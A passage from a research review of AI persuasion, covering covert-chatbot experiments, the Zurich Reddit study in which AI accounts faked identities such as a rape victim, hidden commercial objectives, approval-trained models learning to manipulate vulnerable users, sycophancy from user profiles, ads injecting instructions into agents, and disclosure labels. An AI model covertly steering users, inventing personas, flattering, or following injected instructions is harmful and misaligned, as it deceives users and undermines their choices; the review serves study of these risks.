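| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
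| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims, but they were not clearly more persuasive.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second. When the researchers held it to roughly the message length and writing speed of the coached debaters, it did no better than the debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without those limits. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

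Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more people, but one possibility they suggest is that a long list is more likely to include the argument a person is most receptive to. If so, a belief map might help an AI limited to 12 claims more than one that makes 37, though nobody has tested this.

The fourth experiment measured actual donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. Giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision, so the AI's lead might not carry over to a monthly direct debit.

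Most of the change in attitudes faded. In September 2026, the researchers again asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their views, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading matters less to a persuader who can choose when to make the case. The group campaigning for the car ban, for example, could save its best arguments for the week of the vote.

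### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a longer experiment, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

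The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, these effects would be about 1 point and 11 points. On a two-answer question about the policy, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

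The open conversation worked about as well as those in earlier experiments, so people like these could evidently be persuaded on this policy. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the open conversation and the covert chatbot. If the three groups were of equal size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The covert chatbot's true effect could then be zero, or about a third of the open conversation's.

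The covert chatbot's small effect is harder to explain because the published summary omits how often the policy came up. The result is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If one person in ten discussed it, and the chatbot moved each of them as much as the open conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If everyone discussed it, the covert arguments were about a tenth as effective as the open conversation.

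Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. This is reasonable on either reading, since people who seldom ask about economic policy give a chatbot few chances to change their minds about it. But the two readings have very different implications if the resident asks her assistant how to vote on the car ban. On the first reading, covert arguments might move her about as much as open ones.

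Covert persuasion may also be weaker because the persuader has to limit how much it argues. If an assistant answered a question about parking permits with 37 claims in favour of a car ban, users would soon notice that it was trying to persuade them. The slowed-down AI that could only tie with human debaters was similarly limited. Timing may also have contributed to the difference, since some covert arguments could have come weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation came at the end.

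The covert chatbot knew which side each person was on, but Kalla's summary doesn't mention it having any information about their reasons or cruxes. That information could have helped it choose a better argument for each brief opportunity and find more opportunities. For example, an assistant that knows the resident's crux doesn't have to wait for her to mention the ban. When she asks for help with the accounts of her brother's café, it can remark that takings rose in a town that closed its centre to cars. The result therefore doesn't show how well covert persuasion would work with a full belief map.

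### Personal decisions and repeated conversations

People also ask assistants about their own decisions, and in these conversations the user raises the topic. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and had some of them talk to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back.

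The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. So advice can change what people do without changing their beliefs much. An experiment that measured only attitudes would miss this kind of influence, and a user who checked her belief map for signs of it might miss it too.

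Gorodnichenko and Heil studied advice but didn't compare honest advice with advice slanted towards someone else's interests. They also assigned people to the conversation. Even so, their experiment is closer than Kalla's to the case of the insurance company's assistant. A customer who asks which of three plans to buy has raised the topic herself, wants an answer, and will probably act on it within days, before the effect can fade.

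She may also return to the same decision many times. Surveys cited by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults use AI every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the first conversation's effect. Suppose each monthly conversation moved someone by 9 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, roughly the share that lasted a month in the *Levers* study. The total would level off at 15 points. This assumes the fifth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because the person has probably heard the best arguments by then.

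Kalla's experiment lasted long enough to test the effects of repetition, but only for participants who kept returning to the policy. People plausibly talk to an assistant more often about their savings, their health or a difficult relative than about economic policy.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit

In an earlier experiment, between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose view changes can award a "delta" to the comment responsible. The users did not know they were debating an AI or taking part in research.

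*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three versions of the system. The first was generic. The second adapted its replies to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which language models had guessed from the user's earlier posts. The third was GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote sixteen possible replies, a language model compared them and picked the best, and the account posted it after a random delay.

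According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the experiment had already finished when the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, though it is often described as discontinued. The moderators made it public the following month. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers' preprint was taken down.

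The accounts seem to have been persuasive. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) puts them at the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In a more artificial test, OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of GPT-4o's arguments alongside human ones, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts could also lie, and they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either.

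It was less realistic in another respect, because people on this forum have asked strangers to argue with them, so an AI gets attention that most persuaders have to work to get. They also write out their view and usually their reasons, so even the generic version could start with much of what a belief map would contain.

After the experiment became public, the moderators released the AI accounts' comments with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them, and people checked samples of the labels. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or background, such as being a lawyer or an immigrant. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which the AI did not have, and 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws. Nearly all (93%) disagreed with or corrected the user, though 73% also conceded something. Earlier studies of the forum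 found that most human counterarguments made no claim to authority.

Jaidka and Ahmed found "identity targeting" in 46% of comments, but this figure doesn't measure how often the AI used personal profiles. They applied the label to a comment that mentions teenagers in a discussion of fashionable diagnoses, and to one that mentions American tourists. These comments refer to groups under discussion, and the AI could have written them without knowing anything about the user.

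The archive doesn't show which version of the system wrote which comment, so we can't tell from it whether the guessed attributes helped. Jaidka and Ahmed also haven't compared the AI's comments with human replies in the same threads, so their analysis can't show that the tactics they counted changed people's minds. Claiming a false identity might have been very effective, or the accounts might have succeeded mainly because a model picked the best of sixteen arguments. The data do show that these systems, operating in secret, routinely made up personal histories, which a user can't check by inspecting the argument.

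### Why real-world effects are hard to find

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and in foreign influence operations, and found very little. Such effects ought to be visible somewhere if any campaign or intelligence agency can use an AI that out-argues champion debaters.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because voters saw adverts rather than talking with an AI. The polls could also have been wrong for many other reasons, and the Republicans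 might have done worse without the adverts.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were using AI to hear from more voters by text and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as people did in the experiments with expert persuaders, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been only about 0.2 points.

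Influence operations have had the same trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly, while people in ordinary life close the door or scroll past.

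In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, similarly argues that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is harder and changing a settled view is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI makes the conversation itself almost free, but the cost of reaching people limits the total saving to between a quarter and a half.

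The same difficulty helps to reconcile Kalla's field experiment with *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which Kalla co-wrote. That paper found chatbots more persuasive than standard campaign adverts in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But an advert can reach people who would never agree to a political conversation with a chatbot.

Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and an average professional's. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than the ability to win a text conversation, including building relationships, capturing attention and influencing large groups.

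### When the user starts the conversation

When the resident asks an assistant about the ban, she reads the answer because she wants it, so the assistant doesn't have to win her attention first. Tadepalli's evidence about ignored text messages and unread posts has little bearing on a case like this, and Tadepalli deliberately leaves out other routes, such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Among the evidence here, only Kalla's experiment directly tests covert influence by an assistant that people were already using, and its average effect may be small because they seldom brought up the policy.

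Covert influence of this kind would also be harder to detect than a failed advertising campaign. The resident sees only her own conversations and can't compare them with what the assistant would have told her under different instructions. Outside researchers can't easily make that comparison either. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a work on studying AI use over time, notes that chatbot companies own much of the data on real conversations. Other researchers depend largely on chats that users have chosen to share. Ordinary chat logs also can't establish cause. If people's views change after months of talking to an assistant, the assistant may have caused the change, or they may have asked about the topic because they already had doubts.

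Only large effects would be visible in election results. Suppose an assistant with 10 million users moved them as much as Kalla's covert chatbot did, by 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. About 100,000 people would give a different answer, which could decide a close vote. But polls that are off by four points would not detect the shift, especially if it was spread over many places. This calculation assumes Kalla's estimate is correct, and the true effect could be zero.

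None of this is evidence that such influence is happening. Someone who believes in it can explain away every failure to find it, so the claim needs a direct test. Researchers could repeat Kalla's experiment with decisions that participants already planned to bring to an assistant, such as choosing an insurance plan. Some covert assistants would know the participant's cruxes, others only which plan they preferred at the start, and the researchers would record how often the decision came up. Given the reaction to the Reddit experiment, participants would also need to consent in advance to some deception. The researchers could steer people only between plans that were about equally good for them, and explain the full experiment before anyone signed a contract.

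## Who or what would turn knowledge of a user into steering?

In most persuasion experiments so far, researchers gave the AI a conclusion to argue for. In everyday use, the conclusion would have to come from somewhere else. A company could tell its assistant to favour a product, training could teach a model to seek approval, a model could have leanings or goals of its own, or an outsider could get hold of the user's record. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

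### A company with something to sell

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports an experiment, known as PUPPET, on everyday advice. Each of 1,035 people in the US and UK chose a question they might ask a chatbot about money, health, work, privacy or relationships. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

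GPT-4o had a hidden incentive with about two-thirds of participants. Harmful incentives included getting people to spend more, give away personal details or rely on the chatbot for company. Prosocial incentives had opposite aims, such as getting people to choose cheaper products or seek support from friends. In half of the versions, GPT-4o also received a profile of the person and instructions to use it.

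| What varied | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Hidden incentive, compared with none | 5.8 and 1.4 |
| Harmful incentive, compared with prosocial | About 10 and near zero |
| Harmful incentive with a profile, compared with no profile | 10.4 and 9.7 |

Harmful aims may not be more persuasive in themselves. Many people probably already agreed they should compare prices or talk to their friends, so the prosocial versions could not change their views as much.

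The profile made no significant difference (p = 0.35), although GPT-4o evidently used it. In a small sample of conversations, human raters scored personalization at 3.8 out of 5 with the profile and 2.0 without. But for the harmful versions, the profile's true effect could be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 5, so the experiment could not have detected a half-point gain like the one in the *Levers* study.

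PUPPET also suggests that this kind of influence is hard to detect from transcripts. It compared scores from existing manipulation-detection methods with how far people's beliefs had moved, and none correlated well. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. A detector might flag a conversation full of guilt trips that left the user unmoved, yet miss a polite and very effective recommendation that omitted the cheaper plan.

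In a smaller experiment that measured choices, Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work (*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 2025). Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o tried to help, a second had the hidden objective of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same objective plus a list of established psychological tactics.

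| Version of GPT-4o | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Hidden objective | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 60% | 42% |

(The abstract and the results section give different figures for purchases.)

Giving the AI the list of tactics as well as the objective barely increased the number of harmful switches. It may have made the influence easier to notice, since 29% of participants in the purchasing scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% when the AI had only the objective.

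Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough, but the prompt for their simpler version also told GPT-4o to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and to consider weaknesses associated with the user's personality. All three versions had the participant's scores on a short personality test. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o didn't need a list of tactics, but not how well it would have done without knowing anything about the person. The products were also imaginary and had no brand names, so participants had little reason to keep their first choice.

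Companies can get models to adopt such objectives quite easily. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues gently prompted 23 leading models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites research in which models told to favour sponsors could conceal the sponsorship. It also cites other research in which users often failed to recognize adverts in a chatbot's answers, even when the answers disclosed them.

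Users may be able to defend against the crudest form of this steering by simply asking for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, the best user prompt tested cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table puts the two fares side by side, so the price is hard to leave out. It would help the insurance customer less if she didn't know to ask for a column showing which hospitals each plan covers.

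### What companies do with conversations now

ChatGPT began showing adverts in the United States in February 2026. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that they had reached 89 countries by October, and that OpenAI reported in August that the adverts were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. A language model reads the conversation and proposes adverts that might suit it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the system interprets what the user wants over several turns and auctions the advertising space.

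According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. If the user has turned on personalized adverts, the system can draw on past chats and saved memories as well as the current conversation. OpenAI labels the adverts, says that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and gives advertisers only overall figures such as views and clicks. It doesn't accept political adverts or place adverts near conversations about politics or personal health, so the group campaigning for the car ban could not buy an advert in the resident's chat.

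OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT are still changing. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes between March and August, the latest of which allowed some health and finance advertisers.

Other companies have made different choices:

- **Meta** has used people's conversations with its AI to personalize adverts and posts since December 2025, as Meta (2025) announced that October. Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, reported that users could not opt out, though Meta would exclude some content automatically. Facebook's revised privacy policy covers prompts, replies and feedback, and also what other people tell the AI about a user, according to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.
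- **Google** shows adverts around its AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, and in some countries inside them. It had not put any in its Gemini app when Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) appeared in January.
- **Anthropic** says that it will keep Claude free of adverts and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

The last two descriptions of current policy draw on *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of the field. It found no publicly documented product that openly auctions space inside the text of an AI's answers.

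At least two large companies use conversations to decide which paid messages a person sees. Each either says that this doesn't affect the assistant's answers or doesn't address the question. A labelled advert lets the user see that someone paid for it, but it is still a weak form of steering, because the sponsor chose the conclusion and the system chose when to show it. If the insurance customer has told ChatGPT that all she cares about is keeping her current doctor, that remark could help select an advert, although no company describes a system that looks for what would change a user's mind.

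OpenAI is also testing something closer to the insurance company's assistant. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents in September 2026. A user who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. OpenAI promises on its help page that businesses see only the messages users send them directly, so the agent would presumably have to ask the customer what matters to her. She would know who sponsored the agent but not which facts it had left out.

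### Training that rewards approval

Steering could also arise without anyone asking for it. Suppose a developer trains a model on users' ratings, so that it produces more replies like the ones people liked. Its replies depend on everything in its input, including signs of what sort of person is asking. If one kind of user likes frank advice and another likes flattery, the model gets the best ratings by learning to tell them apart and giving each what they like.

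Suppose 98% of users approve of frank advice 80% of the time and of flattery 50% of the time. The other 2% approve of frank advice 30% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone frank advice | 79.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 50.8% |
| Flatters only the 2% | 80.2% |

Training would favour the last of these. The developer would see approval rise by about one percentage point and could easily mistake this for an ordinary improvement. Someone who tested the model on a hundred random users would find that it flattered only about two of them.

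In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the others. The models needed no separate record of anyone's beliefs because the conversation contained enough clues. But the researchers designed the simulated users, so the experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation but doesn't measure how often this happens in products.

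Real people's ratings seem to reward flattery less than this might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of people's choices between AI replies. It measured how much more often people chose the reply that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The most common result was that both replies agreed with the user equally, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it.

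There were exceptions. When users made an invalid claim about morality or their relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, but slightly negative in a dataset designed to represent people with diverse values. So whether feedback teaches a model to flatter people may depend on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

Developers also use AI judges to score replies during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

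### What a profile does to a model's answers

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, often increases when a model has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, many of them from invented users with false or doubtful beliefs. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

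Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who sent 90 queries each on average. They then gave several models these conversations, or memory profiles based on them, and asked for advice about personal conflicts. They counted a reply as agreeable if it didn't say that the user had done anything wrong. With the memory profiles, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

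Much of this increase doesn't depend on what the profile contains. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a conversation with a different person also made models more agreeable, while a long analytical text made them slightly less so. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models answered the same query for many invented users. Of the sycophantic answers, 57.8% came from queries that triggered sycophancy for at least three-quarters of the users, and only 5.5% came from queries that triggered it for a quarter or fewer. Having any profile may lead a model to respond as it would in a friendly, personal conversation.

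Reflecting a person's particular views requires knowing them. Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. The explanations moved 0.25 to 0.5 points towards a student's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A model with a belief map would not have to infer them.

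These studies don't show that rewarding approval caused the behaviour. A model might reflect users' views because it learned from ordinary writing that people in friendly conversations tend to agree, or because it was instructed to be personal.

### How a map could entrench beliefs

Suppose the resident's assistant has learned to seek approval, and her map lists the shops' trade as her crux. Evidence that shops did well elsewhere would be the most useful thing to show her, but also what she is most likely to dislike. The assistant could talk freely about the buses, where disagreeing with her would lose it little approval, and avoid the shops or mention only the towns where shops suffered.

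She might then become surer that the ban would ruin the shops. The assistant would record her new confidence and address its next answer to someone who seemed to hold the view more strongly, though neither of them would have any new information about the shops. This could leave her as badly informed as steering would, but it isn't steering as defined here because nobody chose her conclusion in advance.

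An agreeable assistant could also make the record inaccurate. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes cases in which a user refers to something the assistant has no record of, and the assistant goes along with it. If the resident said "as I told you, I've always been against this", the assistant might change its record from "leans against" to "firmly against".

The evidence for entrenchment is weaker than the evidence for sycophancy, because these studies measured what the models said, not its effect on users' beliefs. Testing for entrenchment would take an experiment that tracks users' confidence for several weeks, with some assistants trained to raise the crux and others left unchanged.

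### A model with leanings or goals of its own

A model can favour certain conclusions without trying to persuade anyone of them. For example, it may have been trained on more articles supporting car bans than opposing them, and so produce more arguments in favour. A model with a goal would go further and choose what to tell each person to advance that goal.

Some evidence points to leanings, but it is hard to interpret. *The Hidden Puppet Master* included two versions of GPT-4o that had no hidden incentive and were instructed to be neutral. The version with a profile moved people's beliefs by −0.5 points on average, which was statistically equivalent to no change. The version without a profile moved them by 3.5 points, but this was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

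Sabour and colleagues suggest that hidden biases might explain why some people switched to harmful options after talking to their neutral AI assistant. However, about 30% of participants switched to the best option after talking to it. The experiment also had no group that rated the options twice without talking to an assistant, so people might have changed their ratings in both directions anyway.

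A model's leaning may also move users towards better-informed views. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a trial by Hewitt and colleagues in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with language models. Their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of people in deliberative polls, who study and discuss an issue before answering. The average direction of these shifts is reassuring, though a model could still mislead people on particular proposals.

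None of these experiments shows a model using information about someone to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The persuaders in PUPPET and MindGames had instructions, and Williams and colleagues trained their models with a reward. The experiments show that models have some of the necessary abilities, but it is still conjecture that a model would develop such a goal and act on it with users. The neutral results in PUPPET don't rule this out, since they come from single conversations with an old model.

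Researchers could check whether a model has a goal of steering users by asking it the same question hundreds of times, each time with a different user's belief map and no instruction to persuade. A sycophantic model would shift its answers towards each user's existing view. A model with a simple leaning would give everyone much the same one-sided facts. A model with a goal would give different people different facts that all lead to one conclusion, and would leave out whatever would have changed each person's mind. The test wouldn't be perfect, because a model might answer differently if it detected signs of a test.

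### Outsiders who obtain the record

A thief, an abusive partner or a government could also obtain someone's belief map and use it outside the assistant. The map could help them choose arguments for years, as long as the person's views stayed roughly the same. The research and company documents discussed here describe no case of this, so the case for this danger rests on what such a map would contain and on experiments with persuaders who already had information about their targets.

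An outsider may be able to learn something about a user's chat without stealing it, even if OpenAI never shares it. If an advertiser asks ChatGPT to show an advert in a particular kind of conversation and links the advert to a web page used for nothing else, anyone who arrives at the page has probably been having that kind of conversation.

Outsiders can also try to influence the assistant that holds the record. *Ads for Agents* examined MCP servers, external tools that an AI agent can call on for information, that place adverts in the results the model reads. It cites related research in which attackers could buy ordinary web adverts to put malicious content in front of agents that browse the web. Such content might include a hidden instruction for the resident's assistant to recommend a product "for the reasons this user cares about most". The assistant would then tailor the recommendation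 without the outsider ever seeing the map. This combination is hypothetical, but each part resembles something researchers have already observed.

### Which of these depends on a map

| Source of influence | Best evidence | Main gap in the evidence | Need for an explicit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Models with hidden objectives changed people's beliefs and choices | No documented product that slants its answers using a user's record | Low; greatest when the company must choose which facts to leave out |
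| Training on approval | Models learned to target vulnerable simulated users; profiles often make current models more agreeable | Whether users' approval causes this in products, and whether users' beliefs change | Low for general agreement; higher for reflecting particular views |
| A model's own goals | Small or unclear shifts without instructions | Any case of a model using a person's record for a goal nobody gave it | Unknown |
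| An outsider | Several ways to reach the record or the assistant | Any case of persuasion with an obtained record | High, though saved chats would serve almost as well |

The company behind the assistant is the most immediate concern, because it has a motive, can write the assistant's instructions, and needs no new technology. Sycophancy is better documented in ordinary models, but it mostly reinforces what people already think, so it is less useful to someone who wants them all to reach the same conclusion.

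The kinds of influence with the best evidence depend least on an explicit map of the user's beliefs. A company that stopped keeping such maps could still give its assistant a hidden objective, and a model could still flatter people based on their last few messages. Deleting the resident's map but keeping her chats would do little to stop an outsider, who could use a language model to rebuild most of the map from the chats, and she would lose the version she could read and correct.

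## Does telling users about the persuasion protect them?

The law could require a company to disclose that it has instructed its assistant to favour one product. European law now requires chatbots to have an identity label, which is a notice that the user is talking to an AI. An intent disclosure goes further and states what the AI has been instructed to persuade the user of, and how. In the most direct test so far, an identity label didn't make a chatbot any less persuasive, while an intent disclosure roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive effect.

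### One chatbot and three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran this test in the last week of July 2026 and describe it in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Each of 1,500 UK adults talked to GPT-5.6-terra about one of 60 policies for two to six turns. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach by a campaign for the policy. They used the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Levers* study, which also includes an instruction not to reveal that the model is trying to persuade.

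The chatbot was the same for everyone. It couldn't adapt to the notice a participant had seen, because the researchers never sent that information to its server.

| Notice | What participants saw | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 |
| Identity label | A card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, then a banner throughout the chat | 13.1 |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | A similar card and banner, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, its actual instructions, and the fact that these told it to conceal its aim | 6.3 |

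Someone like the resident, who starts at about 40, would on average end up at 53 without a notice, narrowly supporting the ban, and at 46 with the full disclosure, still opposing it.

After adjusting for people's starting positions, the difference between the identity label and no notice was 0.06 points, and any real effect was probably smaller than about 2 points in either direction. The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies.

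People who saw the disclosure argued more with the chatbot. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with about 7% in the other two groups. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but they were not clearly angrier and didn't leave sooner. This suggests that arguing back protected them, but the experiment can't establish that because participants reported how much they had argued only after giving their final views on the policy.

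It is also unclear which part of the disclosure worked, because participants learned the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide that aim all at once. The orders to hide the aim may have been especially off-putting, and a campaign that openly states its aim would have no reason to give them. Such a campaign's disclosure might therefore have less effect than this one.

The experiment used one model, one persuasive prompt, and policies that had been fairly easy to shift in the *Levers* study, though the disclosure worked about as well on the less persuadable half of these policies. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds and then chat for at least two turns. Real users could click past the card, which would weaken the protection, or read it and leave, which would strengthen it. Even with the forced wait, about a fifth of participants didn't correctly recall the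 disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people who see the same notice every day may also stop paying attention to it.

### Why the identity label made no difference

The simplest explanation is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of those who had seen no label, 30% falsely remembered seeing one.

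But the label might have done little even if it had been new information. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The researchers told them it came from an expert AI model, told them it came from a human policy expert, or named no author. Only 31% of those given no author thought an AI had written it, so the AI label was new information for most people. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw. The messages moved views by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups. However, calling the model an expert may have made the message more persuasive, and a plainer label might have had a different effect.

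Labels seem to work better on images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This makes sense, because a photograph of empty shops stops being evidence once the resident knows that an AI made it, whereas a true figure about shop takings is still true when it comes from an AI.

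Telling people they are talking to an AI could matter more if they would otherwise think it was a person, but experiments on this have had conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held. It was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert". Only 45% of the people told it was an expert clearly took it for a human, and 21% suspected it was an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

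In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, it reduced belief by 7.9 points when participants knew it was an AI, and by 13.8 points when the researchers had introduced it as a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain much of the difference.

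Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health is more personal and because people have become warier of chatbots. Nobody has tested either explanation by running the same experiment on several topics or repeating it over time. The difference may also arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people were similar to the rest in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been harder to persuade in general. If so, excluding them made the supposed human look more persuasive than it was.

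If the result holds up, identity labels would be most useful against chatbots that pose as people, like the accounts on r/ChangeMyView. They would help the resident much less, because she has known from the start that her assistant is an AI.

### Why people may argue less with an AI

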